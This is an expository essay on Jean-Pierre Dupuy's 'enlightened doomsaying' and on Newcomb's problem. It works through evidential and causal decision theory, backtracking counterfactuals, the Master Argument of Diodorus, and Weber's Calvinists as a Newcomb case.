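# Newcomb's Problem in Jean-Pierre Dupuy's Theory of Catastrophe

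## Newcomb's problem and the warning that nobody believes

Jean-Pierre Dupuy is a French philosopher who writes about why societies do so little to prevent disasters they can see coming. He thinks people know a catastrophe is coming but do not believe it, because they do not treat the future as real. His remedy, enlightened doomsaying (in French, *catastrophisme éclairé*), is to regard the catastrophe as certain so that people act to avert it. The proposal sounds self-defeating, since a catastrophe that people avert was never certain. Dupuy defends it with an unusual theory of time, which he based partly on his study of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that the American physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A person must take either one box or two, after a reliable predictor of that choice has decided how much money to put inside.

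Dupuy came to philosophy from mathematics and logic. He studied at the École Polytechnique in Paris, later set up a centre for philosophical research there, and taught one quarter a year at Stanford for decades. He says on Stanford's *Jean-Pierre Dupuy* page that catastrophe and the problem of evil have taken up a good portion of his research since 2001, and his work on Newcomb's problem began earlier.

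In 1989 Dupuy published an article on common knowledge, the condition in which everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A chapter on Newcomb's problem followed in 1992, titled "Two temporalities, two rationalities" because it paired two pictures of time with two ways of choosing. In *Temps et rationalité* (1994), he examined several kinds of supposedly irrational behaviour, including imitating others when unsure, the sunk cost fallacy and weakness of will. In all of them, he found, the agent credits herself with power over the past and watches herself as if from outside. People who treat their own act as evidence when choosing, as one-boxers do, show the same pattern, but Dupuy argued that they are still rational. In a 2000 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, he developed these ideas into a concept of equilibrium for the social sciences. He then applied them to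 disasters in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), published in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022).

### Knowing without believing

Dupuy states the diagnosis most briefly in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a paper he first gave at Stanford in April 2005. He starts from the astronomer Martin Rees's forecast that humankind has no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century, then adds the end of cheap fossil fuels, the instability of the regions that hold them, and climate change. He insists that none of this is uncertain. Experts know it, he says, and have told one government after another in vain.

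Dupuy argues that governments fail to act on warnings of catastrophe because nobody can believe the worst will occur. As he puts it, "we do not believe what we know." The more usual explanation is doubt. Under the precautionary principle in the Maastricht treaty, a lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave and irreversible damage, provided the cost is acceptable. Lawmakers who write such a rule assume that missing knowledge holds people back. Dupuy objects that governments had no better record before anyone spoke of precaution, when they waited for the disaster to happen and then acted.

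Dupuy supports this with the philosopher Henri Bergson's recollection that before August 1914 a European war seemed to him both probable and impossible, and that once Germany had declared it, he was astonished at how easily it became part of reality. He also notes that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, people said the worst horror had now become possible, as if it had not been possible the day before. Finally, he cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community recognises a danger only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist.

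These are good illustrations, but they do not rule out other explanations. Dupuy himself mentions two, that experts keep quiet for fear of causing panic and that politicians look only a few years ahead. A person may also fully believe the warnings about climate change and do nothing because she would bear the burden of acting while everyone shared the benefit. Nothing in the paper would let an observer tell her from a disbeliever.

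The claim that there is little uncertainty also needs care, because earlier in the same paper Dupuy argues at length that uncertainty about catastrophes is real and that research cannot remove it. Ecosystems absorb damage up to a threshold and then collapse with no useful warning. Small accidents early in the life of a technology can grow through feedback into something that looks like fate. Nobody can predict the date of a financial crash, because the crash would happen as soon as people anticipated it. The two positions are consistent if people know that their present way of life cannot last but not how or when it will end. Dupuy does assert outright that it cannot last. But a reader who accepts only Rees's even odds does not know that a catastrophe is coming, so the diagnosis of disbelief applies less well to her.

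Dupuy traces this psychology to a mistake about time. People believe that they have free will and could always act otherwise. They infer that there is not yet any fact about what they will do, so that a sentence such as "John will pay back his debt tomorrow" is neither true nor false today. If there is no fact, there is nothing to know, and a future about which nothing can be known has no effect on the present and gives people nothing to fear or hope for. Dupuy calls the inference from free will to an unreal future a fallacy, though he leaves the proof to his 2002 book. The last step, that such a future has no effect on the present, is also open to question. People insure their houses against fires they regard as merely possible, which suggests that an event need not be real, in the philosopher's sense, to motivate them.

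Successful prevention makes warnings even harder to believe. People must believe in a catastrophe beforehand to prevent it, but if they succeed, it never happens and goes back to seeming impossible. The effort then looks wasted, because nothing happened to show that the warning was needed. Dupuy's answer is a conception of time he calls projected time, in which the future is fixed and past and future determine each other in a loop. Anyone who adopts it has to explain how an earlier event can depend on a later one, a question philosophers had already debated in discussing Newcomb's problem.

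### The two boxes

The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the puzzle at a party and published it in 1969. In 1974 Gardner devoted a *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, to Nozick's own restatement. A box in front of you holds 1,000 dollars. A second, opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, which philosophers call one-boxing, or both, which they call two-boxing.

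Before you choose, a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including yours, has already predicted what you will do. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put the million there. If it predicted that you would take both boxes, or that you would leave the choice to a random event, it left the opaque box empty. You know all this, and the being knows that you know it. Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain to test a theory of human psychology.

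| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument compares the rows one column at a time. Two-boxing brings 1,000 dollars more whether the opaque box contains the million or is empty. The predictor has finished its work, so one of the columns is already the true one, and you do better with both boxes in either case. In *Thought experiment 14*, Edmonds (2025) adds a friend who can see into the opaque box through a glass wall at the back. The friend would advise you to take both boxes, whatever they saw.

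The expected-value argument brings in the predictor's record. Let *p* be the probability that the prediction is right, whichever choice you make. Then the average payoffs are

one box: *p* × 1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

The two expected values are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. Above 50.05 per cent, one-boxing has the higher expected value. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough, because the opaque box can hold a thousand times as much as the other. With a predictor who is right 99 times in 100, one box is worth 990,000 dollars on average and both boxes 11,000. If each additional dollar is worth less to you than the one before, the exact threshold will be different.

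Many of Gardner's readers rejected the dominance argument. They wrote that it is sound only when the probabilities of the states are the same whatever one chooses, and that here they differ depending on the choice, since a person who takes both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty. Nozick had considered this rule in his original essay and rejected it, because an act can be a sign of a state of the world without influencing it. If one inherited gene produced both a disease and a taste for scholarship, giving up scholarship would not remove the gene. Nozick held that dominance applies when the act does not affect the state, so he thought, uneasily, that it applies to the boxes as well.

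### Two rules of choice

Decision theorists have since turned the two arguments into general rules. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays on the puzzle, gives a compact version of both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news, the one with the highest expected value conditional on your doing it:

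EDT: choose the act *A* with the highest Σ Pr(*S* | *A*) × V(*S* & *A*)

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation:

CDT: choose the act *A* with the highest Σ Pr(*S*) × V(*S* & *A*)

Here the *S* are the possible states of the world, which your act does not cause, V is the value of doing *A* in state *S*, and Σ sums over all the states. The formulas differ only in how they weight each state. An evidential reasoner uses the state's probability given the act, Pr(*S* | *A*), while a causal reasoner uses its unconditional probability, Pr(*S*).

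In Newcomb's problem the states are "the million is there" and "the box is empty". An evidential reasoner who trusts a 99 per cent predictor gives the million a probability of 0.99 if she takes one box and 0.01 if she takes both. Her expected values are the 990,000 and 11,000 dollars above, so she takes one box. A causal reasoner gives the million the same probability *q* for both acts, since nothing he does now can put it in or take it out. One box is then worth 1,000,000*q* dollars and both boxes 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so he takes both.

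The causal calculation does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, so raising that accuracy from 60 to 99.9 per cent changes what a causal reasoner expects to find but not what he does. An evidential reasoner's choice does depend on how predictable she is. As Gallow points out, if she thought she could choose in a way the predictor could not foresee, she would do so and take both boxes too. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) trace the conflict to different assumptions about how choice and prediction are connected. They represent the connection as a Bayes net, a diagram of which variables depend on which, and show that each recommendation presupposes a different net.

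One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Nozick stresses that two-boxers fully expect to leave with 1,000 dollars, without hoping to outwit the predictor, and still think that taking both boxes is right. Yost and Mebius, in *The Obvious Problem That No One Can Agree On*, a 2026 video for the science channel Veritasium, recall the best-known reply, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave in 1978. Gibbard and Harper admit that two-boxers fare worse but attribute this to the setup, since someone who is good at predicting behaviour can arrange for irrational people to do well. The reply is consistent, but a two-boxer who gives it must accept that reasoning correctly will predictably leave him poorer every time he meets such a predictor.

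### How people divide

Nozick put the problem to many friends and students. He wrote that nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly."

More professional philosophers favour two-boxing than one-boxing, according to two surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, a database of philosophical writing. In 2009, 292 of 931 respondents (31.4 per cent) accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 198 (21.3 per cent) accepted or leaned towards one, and 441 gave some other answer. In 2020, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0 per cent favoured two boxes and 31.2 per cent one box, excluding the 714 of 1,785 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

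The figures do not show that both camps grew. Bourget and Chalmers (2023) warn in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that the 2020 survey drew on a much broader population and made it easier to endorse several answers. They also note that the 2009 percentages counted people who had skipped the question or did not know the problem. Among those who picked a side, two-boxers made up 60 per cent in 2009 and 56 per cent in 2020. The change in population could explain this difference.

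Outside the profession, by contrast, opinion leans towards one box. Of the first 148 letters from Gardner's readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured one box and 37 both. Most of the rest held that the conditions were impossible or contradictory, and five proposed cheating. The *Guardian* polled its readers in 2016, after Edmonds had argued in its pages for two boxes and the philosopher Arif Ahmed for one, and 53.5 per cent of 31,854 voters chose one. Yost and Mebius polled the Veritasium audience for their video and got more than 24,000 responses, two-thirds of them for one box. All of these people chose to answer, so the exact shares mean little, but the three groups, polled over half a century, leaned in the same direction. Dupuy defends one-boxing against most of the philosophers who have taken a side, so it is useful to him that so many people find it natural, though that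 does not make them right.

### What the boxes have to do with disaster

Edmonds had always taken both boxes because he thought a cause must come before its effect, but the philosopher Huw Price persuaded him to change sides. Price holds that a cause is a means to an end, so if taking one box is how you get the million into it, then taking one box is a cause of the million being there. Dupuy instead accepts that the choice does not cause the prediction, but holds that the prediction would have been different had the choice been different. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, and Dupuy claims that it can run from the present to the past where causation does not.

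On the Stanford page, Dupuy describes his aim as a third position beyond fatalism and complacency. The fatalist holds that the disaster is coming and that nothing anyone does can affect it, which is how the two-boxer thinks about the contents of the opaque box. The complacent person holds that nothing is settled yet, so there is nothing yet to fear. Dupuy's position would have to treat the disaster as settled enough for people to believe in it and still dependent on what they do. One-boxers already think about the million this way. They believe that whether it is in the box is already settled, and that it depends on a choice they have yet to make. The boxes are an imperfect model, since the predictor's act lies in the past and the disaster in the future, and Dupuy needs an argument to extend the reasoning from one to the other.

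## How a choice can bear on a past it did not cause

Dupuy claims that the million depends on your choice, although your choice does not cause it to be there. This claim relies on a distinction people usually overlook, between causing something and making a difference to what would have been the case.

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have been true if something had been different. Dupuy (2018), in *Science without Philosophy*, uses a stock example to distinguish counterfactuals from ordinary conditionals. If Shakespeare did not write *Hamlet*, someone else did, because the play exists and must have an author. But it is very doubtful that someone else would have written it if Shakespeare had not. We judge the ordinary conditional by keeping the play and inferring another author, whereas we judge the counterfactual by imagining a world close to ours in which Shakespeare wrote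 no such play and working out what else would be different.

An effect normally depends counterfactually on its cause, as when a match would not have lit had nobody struck it. But such dependence also occurs in cases nobody would call causal. *Diabolical Diagramming* (Shores 2022), which compares Dupuy with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, gives an everyday example. Shores is writing in Ankara, many hours from New York by any available transport, so if he were in New York now, he would not have been in Ankara a second ago. This is a true backtracking counterfactual, a statement of how the past would have differed had the present differed. Yet his being in Ankara now did not cause him to be there a second ago.

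Dupuy's own version of the distinction goes back to his 1992 chapter and his 2000 paper. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy 2015), a work of game theory, restates it. The paper argues that people correctly notice that the present does not cause the past, but wrongly infer that the past would have been the same whatever happened now. Its counterexample is that measurements on two entangled photons give correlated results although neither result causes the other.

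They then equate counterfactual dependence with statistical dependence, but the two can differ. A falling barometer and a coming storm are statistically dependent, but if somebody had jammed the needle, the storm would have come anyway. Whether a correlation supports a counterfactual depends on what produces it. In Newcomb's problem, the correlation is most naturally explained by the state of your brain before the prediction, which the predictor reads and which later leads to your choice. One may reason that if you had chosen otherwise, your brain would have been in a different state beforehand, and the predictor would have read that state instead. This reasoning goes from the choice back to its cause and then forward to the prediction, without the choice acting on the past.

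### What the two-boxer holds fixed

The fixity of the past is the principle that, in weighing what would happen if you acted otherwise, you must hold the past as it actually was. Two-boxers rarely state it because it seems too obvious to state. Written out in full, the dominance argument looks like this:

1. The predictor has finished, so the million is either in the opaque box or not.
2. Suppose it is there. Your choice does not cause it to be there.
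3. It would therefore be there whichever choice you made.
4. So you would get 1,001,000 dollars by taking both boxes and 1,000,000 by taking one.
5. Suppose instead that the box is empty. By the same reasoning you would get 1,000 dollars with both boxes and nothing with one.
6. Either way, you would get 1,000 dollars more by taking both.

Step 3 introduces the assumption that the past is fixed, which does not follow from step 2. Shores's location a second ago was not an effect of where he is now, but it would have been different if he were in New York now. Without step 3, the comparison in step 4 is unsupported, because you no longer know that the million would be there whichever choice you made.

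Dropping the principle is not quite enough to make you a one-boxer. You also have to hold that the prediction would have matched your choice, whichever you made. Someone might give up strict fixity and think only that, had she chosen otherwise, a few of her brain cells would have behaved differently in the last second, which would not change whether the million was in the box. But suppose the prediction would have matched. If you take both boxes and find 1,000 dollars, you would have had a million by taking one, because the predictor would have foreseen it. If you take one box and find the million, you would have had only 1,000 by taking both. Both comparisons favour one-boxing by 999,000 dollars.

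Fourny and colleagues explain the contrast through two models of competing firms. In Cournot's model, each firm takes its rival's output as given and picks the best reply. In Stackelberg's, a leading firm works out how its rival will react before it decides. The two-boxer takes the predictor's move as given, like a Cournot rival's. The one-boxer treats the predictor as a Stackelberg follower because the predictor, though it moves first, reacts to the choice it anticipates. According to Fourny and colleagues, Dupuy named the corresponding pictures of time in the 2000 paper: occurring time, in which the past is fixed and the future branches like a decision tree, and projected time.

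### Two predictors with the same record

A predictor might be right about every choice anyone ever makes, even though it would have been wrong if one of those people had chosen differently. An essential predictor is right about your choice and would also have been right if you had chosen differently. Fourny and colleagues trace the whole disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to this difference. Two-boxers think a correct prediction could have been wrong, whereas one-boxers think it would have been correct whatever the person chose.

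| You take | You get | Had you chosen otherwise, with a predictor that merely never errs | Had you chosen otherwise, with an essential predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor merely never errs, a woman who takes both boxes wins 1,000 dollars and has nothing to regret, since taking one box would have left her with nothing. A man who takes one box wins a million dollars but would have won 1,000 more by taking both. If the predictor is essential, the man did as well as he could, and the woman would have won a million dollars by taking one box.

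The actual results are the same for both predictors, so you cannot tell from a list of past successes which one you face. The original puzzle gives you only such a list. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) describes a being that, as far as you know, has never been wrong about you and that you are almost certain will be right this time. In *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*, Weber (2016) observes that the early discussions also justified the predictor's accuracy by its past performance. He also cites Jordan Howard Sobel's 1988 objection that an agent cannot be sure beforehand that he is unable to falsify the prediction.

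One-boxers can answer that regularities often support counterfactuals. We have seen enough matches light to say that an unstruck match would have lit if someone had struck it. Likewise, they can argue, if the predictor has foreseen the choices of thousands of people, some taking one box and some both, we can conclude that it would have foreseen yours had you chosen the other way. The two-boxer replies that we learn from experience with matches what striking does, whereas we learn from the predictor's record only which choices go with which kinds of people. We therefore cannot infer from the record what would have been in the box if a person of the two-boxing kind had taken one box on a whim, and I know of no number of successes that would settle this.

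Both sides would expect a longer list to look just the same.

Fourny and colleagues conclude that the two camps are equally rational and merely start from opposite assumptions. They add that the one-boxer's reasoning makes sense as long as the player believes that others can read her mind. That belief may make her choice reasonable, but it does not make the assumption true, and at most one of the two assumptions can be true of any given predictor.

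### Paul's lawn and the ants

Theologians discussed an essential predictor long before Newcomb. If God knows everything and cannot be mistaken, then yesterday he already held a true belief about what you will do tomorrow. You can do nothing about what he believed yesterday, so it seems that you can do only what he foresaw. This argument relies on the past being fixed, just as the dominance argument does.

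William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century English Franciscan, answered that some truths are about the past only in their wording. "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is entirely about the past. "It was true yesterday that Paul would mow his lawn tomorrow" is in the past tense, but it is really about tomorrow, and Paul can still decide not to mow. Philosophers now call the first kind of fact hard and the second kind soft. On Ockham's view, only hard facts are beyond anyone's power, and God's past beliefs about what people will freely do are soft.

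This would not help a one-boxer much. Perhaps the correctness of a prediction is a soft fact, but the money in a box is a hard one. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga dealt with hard facts in *On Ockham's Way Out* (1986). In his example, a colony of ants moved into Paul's garden last Saturday. God wants the colony to survive, and it would not survive if Paul mowed this afternoon. Paul will not mow, and God knew it. Had Paul been going to mow, God would have foreseen it and kept the ants away. So Paul can mow this afternoon, and if he did, the ants would not have moved in last Saturday. He cannot cause them to have stayed away, but he has what philosophers call counterfactual power over the past.

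The ants correspond to the million, and God to a predictor who arranges things in view of what he foresees. But the story works only because Plantinga's God is essentially omniscient, meaning that he could not hold a false belief. This rules out the case in which Paul mows and the ants are there. Dupuy, working with Fourny and Reiche, gives God's role to the players themselves, who share common knowledge of how the game will end and would have shared it had the ending been different. Real people do not know one another this well, and Dupuy does not claim that they do. Shores reports that Dupuy wants a theory of time to be consistent and useful rather than true, and that he cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought one could choose a geometry for its convenience. A planner may well choose a picture of time that way, but someone facing the boxes cannot, because the money depends on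 what the predictor is actually like.

### The Master Argument

Dupuy writes on the Stanford page that he has spent some fifteen years on a new solution to a much older puzzle about fixed pasts and open futures. Diodorus Cronus, a Greek logician of the fourth and third centuries BC, was famous for what the ancients called the Master Argument. Its aim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialectical School*, was to prove that only the actual is possible, where the actual includes what will happen later. The Stoic Epictetus recorded three claims that Diodorus thought incompatible. Rahman (2020), in *Jules Vuillemin on the Aristotelian Notion of the Possible*, discusses them and the modern attempts to recover the proof:

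- Everything that is past and true is necessary.
- The impossible does not follow from the possible.
- Something is possible that neither is nor will be true.

Diodorus kept the claims about the past and about what follows from the possible, and rejected the claim that some possibilities never come true. Aristotle had accepted it. A cloak could be cut up, he thought, even if nobody ever cuts it. The logician Arthur Prior worked out in 1955 how the contradiction might arise, and with Aristotle's cloak his proof goes as follows:

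1. Suppose that nobody is cutting the cloak now and nobody ever will.
2. Then it was already true a moment ago that nobody would ever cut it.
3. This is a truth about the past, so it is necessary.
4. If somebody were cutting the cloak now, it would not have been true a moment ago that nobody would ever cut it.
5. So the cutting of the cloak entails the falsehood of a necessary truth, which is impossible.
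6. The impossible does not follow from the possible, so the cutting of the cloak is impossible.

Ockham would reject step 3, since what was true a moment ago about all later times is a soft fact. The French philosopher Jules Vuillemin objected to step 2, for which Prior had to assume that time consists of separate moments. Otherwise there is no last moment before now, and somebody might have cut the cloak between any earlier moment and now. Aristotle did not believe that time consists of separate moments, so Diodorus could hardly have used that assumption against him.

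Vuillemin instead took "possible" in Aristotle's sense of a potentiality, which is directed at the future and cannot be realised in the past. If the cloak can be cut at some later time, there must be a moment, now or later, when it can be cut at that very moment. Vuillemin then added a principle of conditional necessity, which holds that only what is happening at a given moment can happen at that moment. It follows that every genuine potentiality is realised sooner or later. Rahman thinks Vuillemin was right to tie possibility to particular times but finds his formal system hard to follow, because Vuillemin never set out its rules systematically. Vuillemin used the argument to classify philosophical systems by the claim each one gives up.

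Dupuy restates the three claims as axioms: the past is fixed, the possible cannot beget the impossible, and the future is open. In his account of projected time in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he argues that once the future is fixed, any event that is not part of the present or the future is impossible. This is Diodorus's own conclusion, and it requires Dupuy to give up the open future. But Diodorus reached it by holding the past fixed, while Dupuy lets the past depend on what comes later, so he also gives up the fixity of the past, at least in the two-boxer's sense. Giving up either axiom would have removed the contradiction. Giving up both serves his purposes, since one-boxing requires a past that could have been different and his case for taking disasters seriously requires a settled future.

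If the choice you do not make is impossible, then on the usual theory of counterfactuals every statement about what would have followed from it is trivially true. "Had you taken both boxes, the opaque one would have been empty" is true, but so is "had you taken both boxes, you would have gone home with 1,001,000 dollars". Dupuy avoids this by letting possibility change with time. He holds that an event can fail to occur until it occurs, and that once it has occurred it has always been necessary. Shores explains that the truth of a statement about what is possible or necessary therefore depends on when somebody makes it. While you deliberate, both choices are possible and you can compare them, but once you have chosen, the other choice was never possible. This is consistent, but a true statement about what was possible yesterday can become false tomorrow, and many logicians would rather give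 up some other assumption than accept that.

### Whether the chooser is still free

Dupuy insists that people keep their free will in a world with a fixed future. His reason is easiest to follow from three assumptions that cannot all be true: the predictor is essential, the past is fixed, and you can choose otherwise. Suppose the predictor foresaw that you would take one box. If you can choose otherwise, you can take both. If the past is fixed, the prediction would have been the same even if you had taken both. The predictor would then have been wrong, but an essential predictor would have been right whatever you chose.

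Two-boxers usually avoid the paradox by denying that the predictor is essential, and fatalists by denying that you can choose otherwise. Dupuy gives up the fixity of the past, so he can keep both the essential predictor and the freedom to choose. Fourny and colleagues stress that this breaks no law of physics, since nobody changes or causally affects the past.

The same move bears on a well-known argument against free will. In *The counterfactual structure of the consequence argument*, Rummens summarises Peter van Inwagen as arguing that in a deterministic world you could do otherwise only if you could change the distant past or the laws of nature, and that you can change neither. Someone who accepts counterfactual power over the past can agree that you cannot cause the past to be different, but still maintain that you can do something such that, if you did it, the past would have been different.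 Plantinga's Paul has this ability. A critic will say that it is not worth much, because although you would have chosen otherwise if your brain had been in another state last week, you had no means of putting it in that state.

Dupuy himself describes freedom more modestly in *Science without Philosophy*. He writes that to think of ourselves as free in a deterministic world, we must resort to the fiction that we can start new causal chains by our own will. We need this fiction to judge our actions and weigh their consequences. This is less than the free will he promised in his 2005 paper, but it may be all that deliberation requires, since a person has to treat her options as open to compare them.

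On Shores's reading, the future in projected time does not depend counterfactually on the present at all. Dupuy illustrates this with Oedipus, who would have killed his father whatever he and his parents had done to prevent it. If this were true of everything that comes after a choice, the case for one-boxing would fail, because the money you take home comes after your choice and has to depend on it. The claim makes sense only for the predicted event, which in Newcomb's problem is the choice itself. The predictor can treat the choice as settled when filling the boxes, but a chooser who did so would have nothing left to decide.

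### The case against backtracking

The standard objection comes from the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) he discusses two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis grants that we can be persuaded of the second conclusion, but thinks this takes a special context and that we return to the first once that context is gone. Ordinarily we hold the past fixed and ask what would follow.

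He explained the habit through similarity between possible worlds. A counterfactual is true if its consequence holds in the worlds most like ours in which its "if" clause is true. In judging similarity, we give most weight to avoiding large, widespread breaches of the laws of nature, and then to keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same. Avoiding a tiny local breach matters less than either. So the nearest world in which you take the other option matches ours until just before you choose, when a few neurons fire differently. By then the predictor has already filled the boxes, so the million is there only if it is there in our world.

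Lewis's account can accommodate the man in Ankara. Lewis allowed the past to differ as much as necessary during a short transition before the imagined event, and being in New York requires a journey. But choosing a different box requires no change in what a predictor did last week. The Ankara example therefore shows that some backtracking counterfactuals are true, but not that the one-boxer's is.

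How much an essential predictor changes the case depends on how strong "essential" is. If the predictor's accuracy rests only on laws of nature, the small breach of those laws that Lewis allows can separate the choice from the prediction. If a mismatch is absolutely impossible, as with Plantinga's God, then the opaque box is empty in every world where you take both boxes, and even Lewis's theory makes the one-boxer's counterfactual true.

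Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already turned the ordinary reading into a rule of choice in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). Where an evidential reasoner weights each outcome by its probability given the act, they weight it by the probability of a counterfactual:

U(*A*) = Σ Pr(if I did *A*, *O* would result) × V(*O*)

Here the *O* are the possible outcomes and V is their value. To evaluate the counterfactual, they consider only worlds that are like the actual one up to the time of decision, which excludes backtracking by definition. Their reason is that an act is worth doing for what it brings about. A backtracking counterfactual shows only what the act would be a sign of, and Lewis accused people who choose on that basis of "managing the news". Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, point out that for Lewis the order of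 events was not essential, and the prediction could even come after the choice, provided the choice did not causally influence it.

Common sense is on the same side, as Dupuy discovered on a walk through a canyon in Colorado. When he saw his thirteen-year-old daughter scratching her name into the sandstone, he asked her to imagine what would happen if the tens of millions of yearly visitors did the same. She answered that if the others did as she did, it was not her fault. Dupuy does not claim to have refuted her, but he thinks her morality suits a world where the effects that matter are nearby and caused by one's own acts. He thinks it is poorly suited to global warming, where the damage comes from countless acts too small to notice.

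### Two replies

In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem* (1981), Terence Horgan accepted Lewis's account of the ordinary reading of counterfactuals but still defended one-boxing. Lewis allows that context can call for another reading, so it remains open which one a person should use when she has to choose. Horgan argued that she should hold the predictor's success fixed rather than the past. She is virtually certain that the predictor is right about her, and therefore that she will neither get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes nor get nothing by taking one. Horgan concluded that she should not let those two outcomes decide what she does.

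The two-boxer answers that these outcomes are relevant because they are what would happen if she switched, however sure she is that she will not. Each side is now using its own reading of "would" to justify that reading. Horgan came to agree, and in 1985 he called the dispute a stalemate. Bourne and Caddick Bourne reach a similar verdict. When the one-boxer asks why the two-boxer is not rich, the two-boxer can ask why the one-boxer left 1,000 dollars behind, and neither question gives the other person a reason that counts by his own standards.

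Wolpert and Benford try to get past the deadlock without talking about causes or counterfactuals. Let *y* be your choice and *g* the prediction. There are two ways to break down the probability of any combination of them:

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)

P(*y*, *g*) = P(*y* | *g*) × P(*g*)

The one-boxer has the top line in mind, where the predictor controls P(*g* | *y*), that is, how well predictions match choices, and you control P(*y*). The two-boxer has the bottom line in mind, where the predictor controls P(*g*) and you control P(*y* | *g*), which you can make the same whatever the prediction was. Both would say that you have free will, but they mean that you control different things.

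Wolpert and Benford prove that you and the predictor cannot both have the control that the two pictures give you. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α, greater than one half, whichever choice you make, and that you take both boxes with probability *z*. If your choice is independent of the prediction, the odds of your taking both boxes must be the same after either prediction:

α*z* / (1 − α)(1 − *z*) = (1 − α)*z* / α(1 − *z*)

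For any *z* between 0 and 1 this reduces to α² = (1 − α)², which holds only if α is one half. So if the predictor does better than chance, your choice can be independent of the prediction only if you are certain to take both boxes or certain to take one. If the predictor is perfect, being certain to take one is better, because it brings the million. Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of a perfect predictor a red herring because the impossibility arises at any accuracy above one half.

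Time does not appear in these equations, so the result is the same if the predictor acts after you have chosen, or watches you choose. Wolpert and Benford think this makes the contrast starker, because the one-boxer then resembles someone who knows he is being watched, and the two-boxer someone who is sure he can hide his choice completely. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has no answer until somebody specifies which game you are playing.

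Fourny and colleagues cite this analysis in support of their own, but it suits Dupuy less well than they suggest. A two-boxer can object that the story does specify the game, because the predictor has finished before you begin. Wolpert and Benford also remark that, in terms of causal diagrams, the choice causally influences the prediction in the one-boxer's game. Dupuy denies any such influence but still wants the prediction to depend on the choice. The equations have no separate term for this kind of dependence. In their notation, an essential predictor is one for whom P(*g* | *y*) would have stayed the same whichever choice you had made, and you cannot work out from the probabilities of what people actually choose whether you are facing one.

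## Calvinists, smokers and evidential decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, somebody reads your character and fills a box accordingly, so it makes sense to ask whether its contents would have been different if you had chosen differently. Some other problems have the same pattern of payoffs but no predictor, and the act is only a sign of something already settled. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which ranks acts by how good the news of them would be, seems to recommend choosing the act that is the better sign. Dupuy agrees with EDT about Newcomb's problem, but he has given conflicting answers about these other cases.

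### Why a Calvinist works

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), the sociologist Max Weber asked why people who believed in predestination worked so hard. Calvinists held that God had decided long before their birth whom he would save, and that nobody could earn or forfeit a place among the elect. One might expect people who believed this to simply enjoy themselves. Weber thought they took diligence, thrift and worldly success as signs of election, and lived so as to show them.

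Bertram (2012), in *Max Weber’s Newcomb problem*, matches this story to the boxes piece by piece. God has already saved or damned you, just as the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and you do not know which. Salvation stands in for the million and the pleasures of an idle life for the 1,000 dollars. The outcomes then look like this:

| | God has chosen you | God has not chosen you |
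|---|---|---|
| You work and save | Heaven, after a hard life | Hell, after a hard life |
| You party | Heaven, after a pleasant life | Hell, after a pleasant life |

Partying is better than working in either column, so by the dominance argument the Calvinist should party. But he believes that hard work is correlated with election, and that a life of partying would be evidence of his damnation. He cares far more about heaven than about parties, so he works, which is equivalent to taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

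Bertram found that the sociologist Zenonas Norkus had already published the comparison. Readers of his post pointed to two earlier related examples, a Calvinist in Michael Resnik's 1987 textbook *Choices* and a remark on the theologian Jonathan Edwards by Richard Jeffrey, the American philosopher who founded EDT. In *Newcomb's Problem and Backward Causality* (2000), Suzuki formalizes the comparison, with God as a perfect predictor, and concludes that logic alone cannot settle what the player should do, because the real choice is between forward and backward causality.

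Casting God as a predictor is doubtful theology, as several of Bertram's readers objected. Calvin held that everyone deserves damnation and that God's choice of whom to save does not respond to anyone's conduct, even conduct he foresees. The link between conduct and salvation must then come from God's decree, which gives the elect both the grace to live uprightly and a place in heaven. Philosophers call this a common-cause case, in which an act and an outcome are correlated because a third factor produces both. The payoff table stays the same, but nobody in the past has reacted to what the Calvinist would do.

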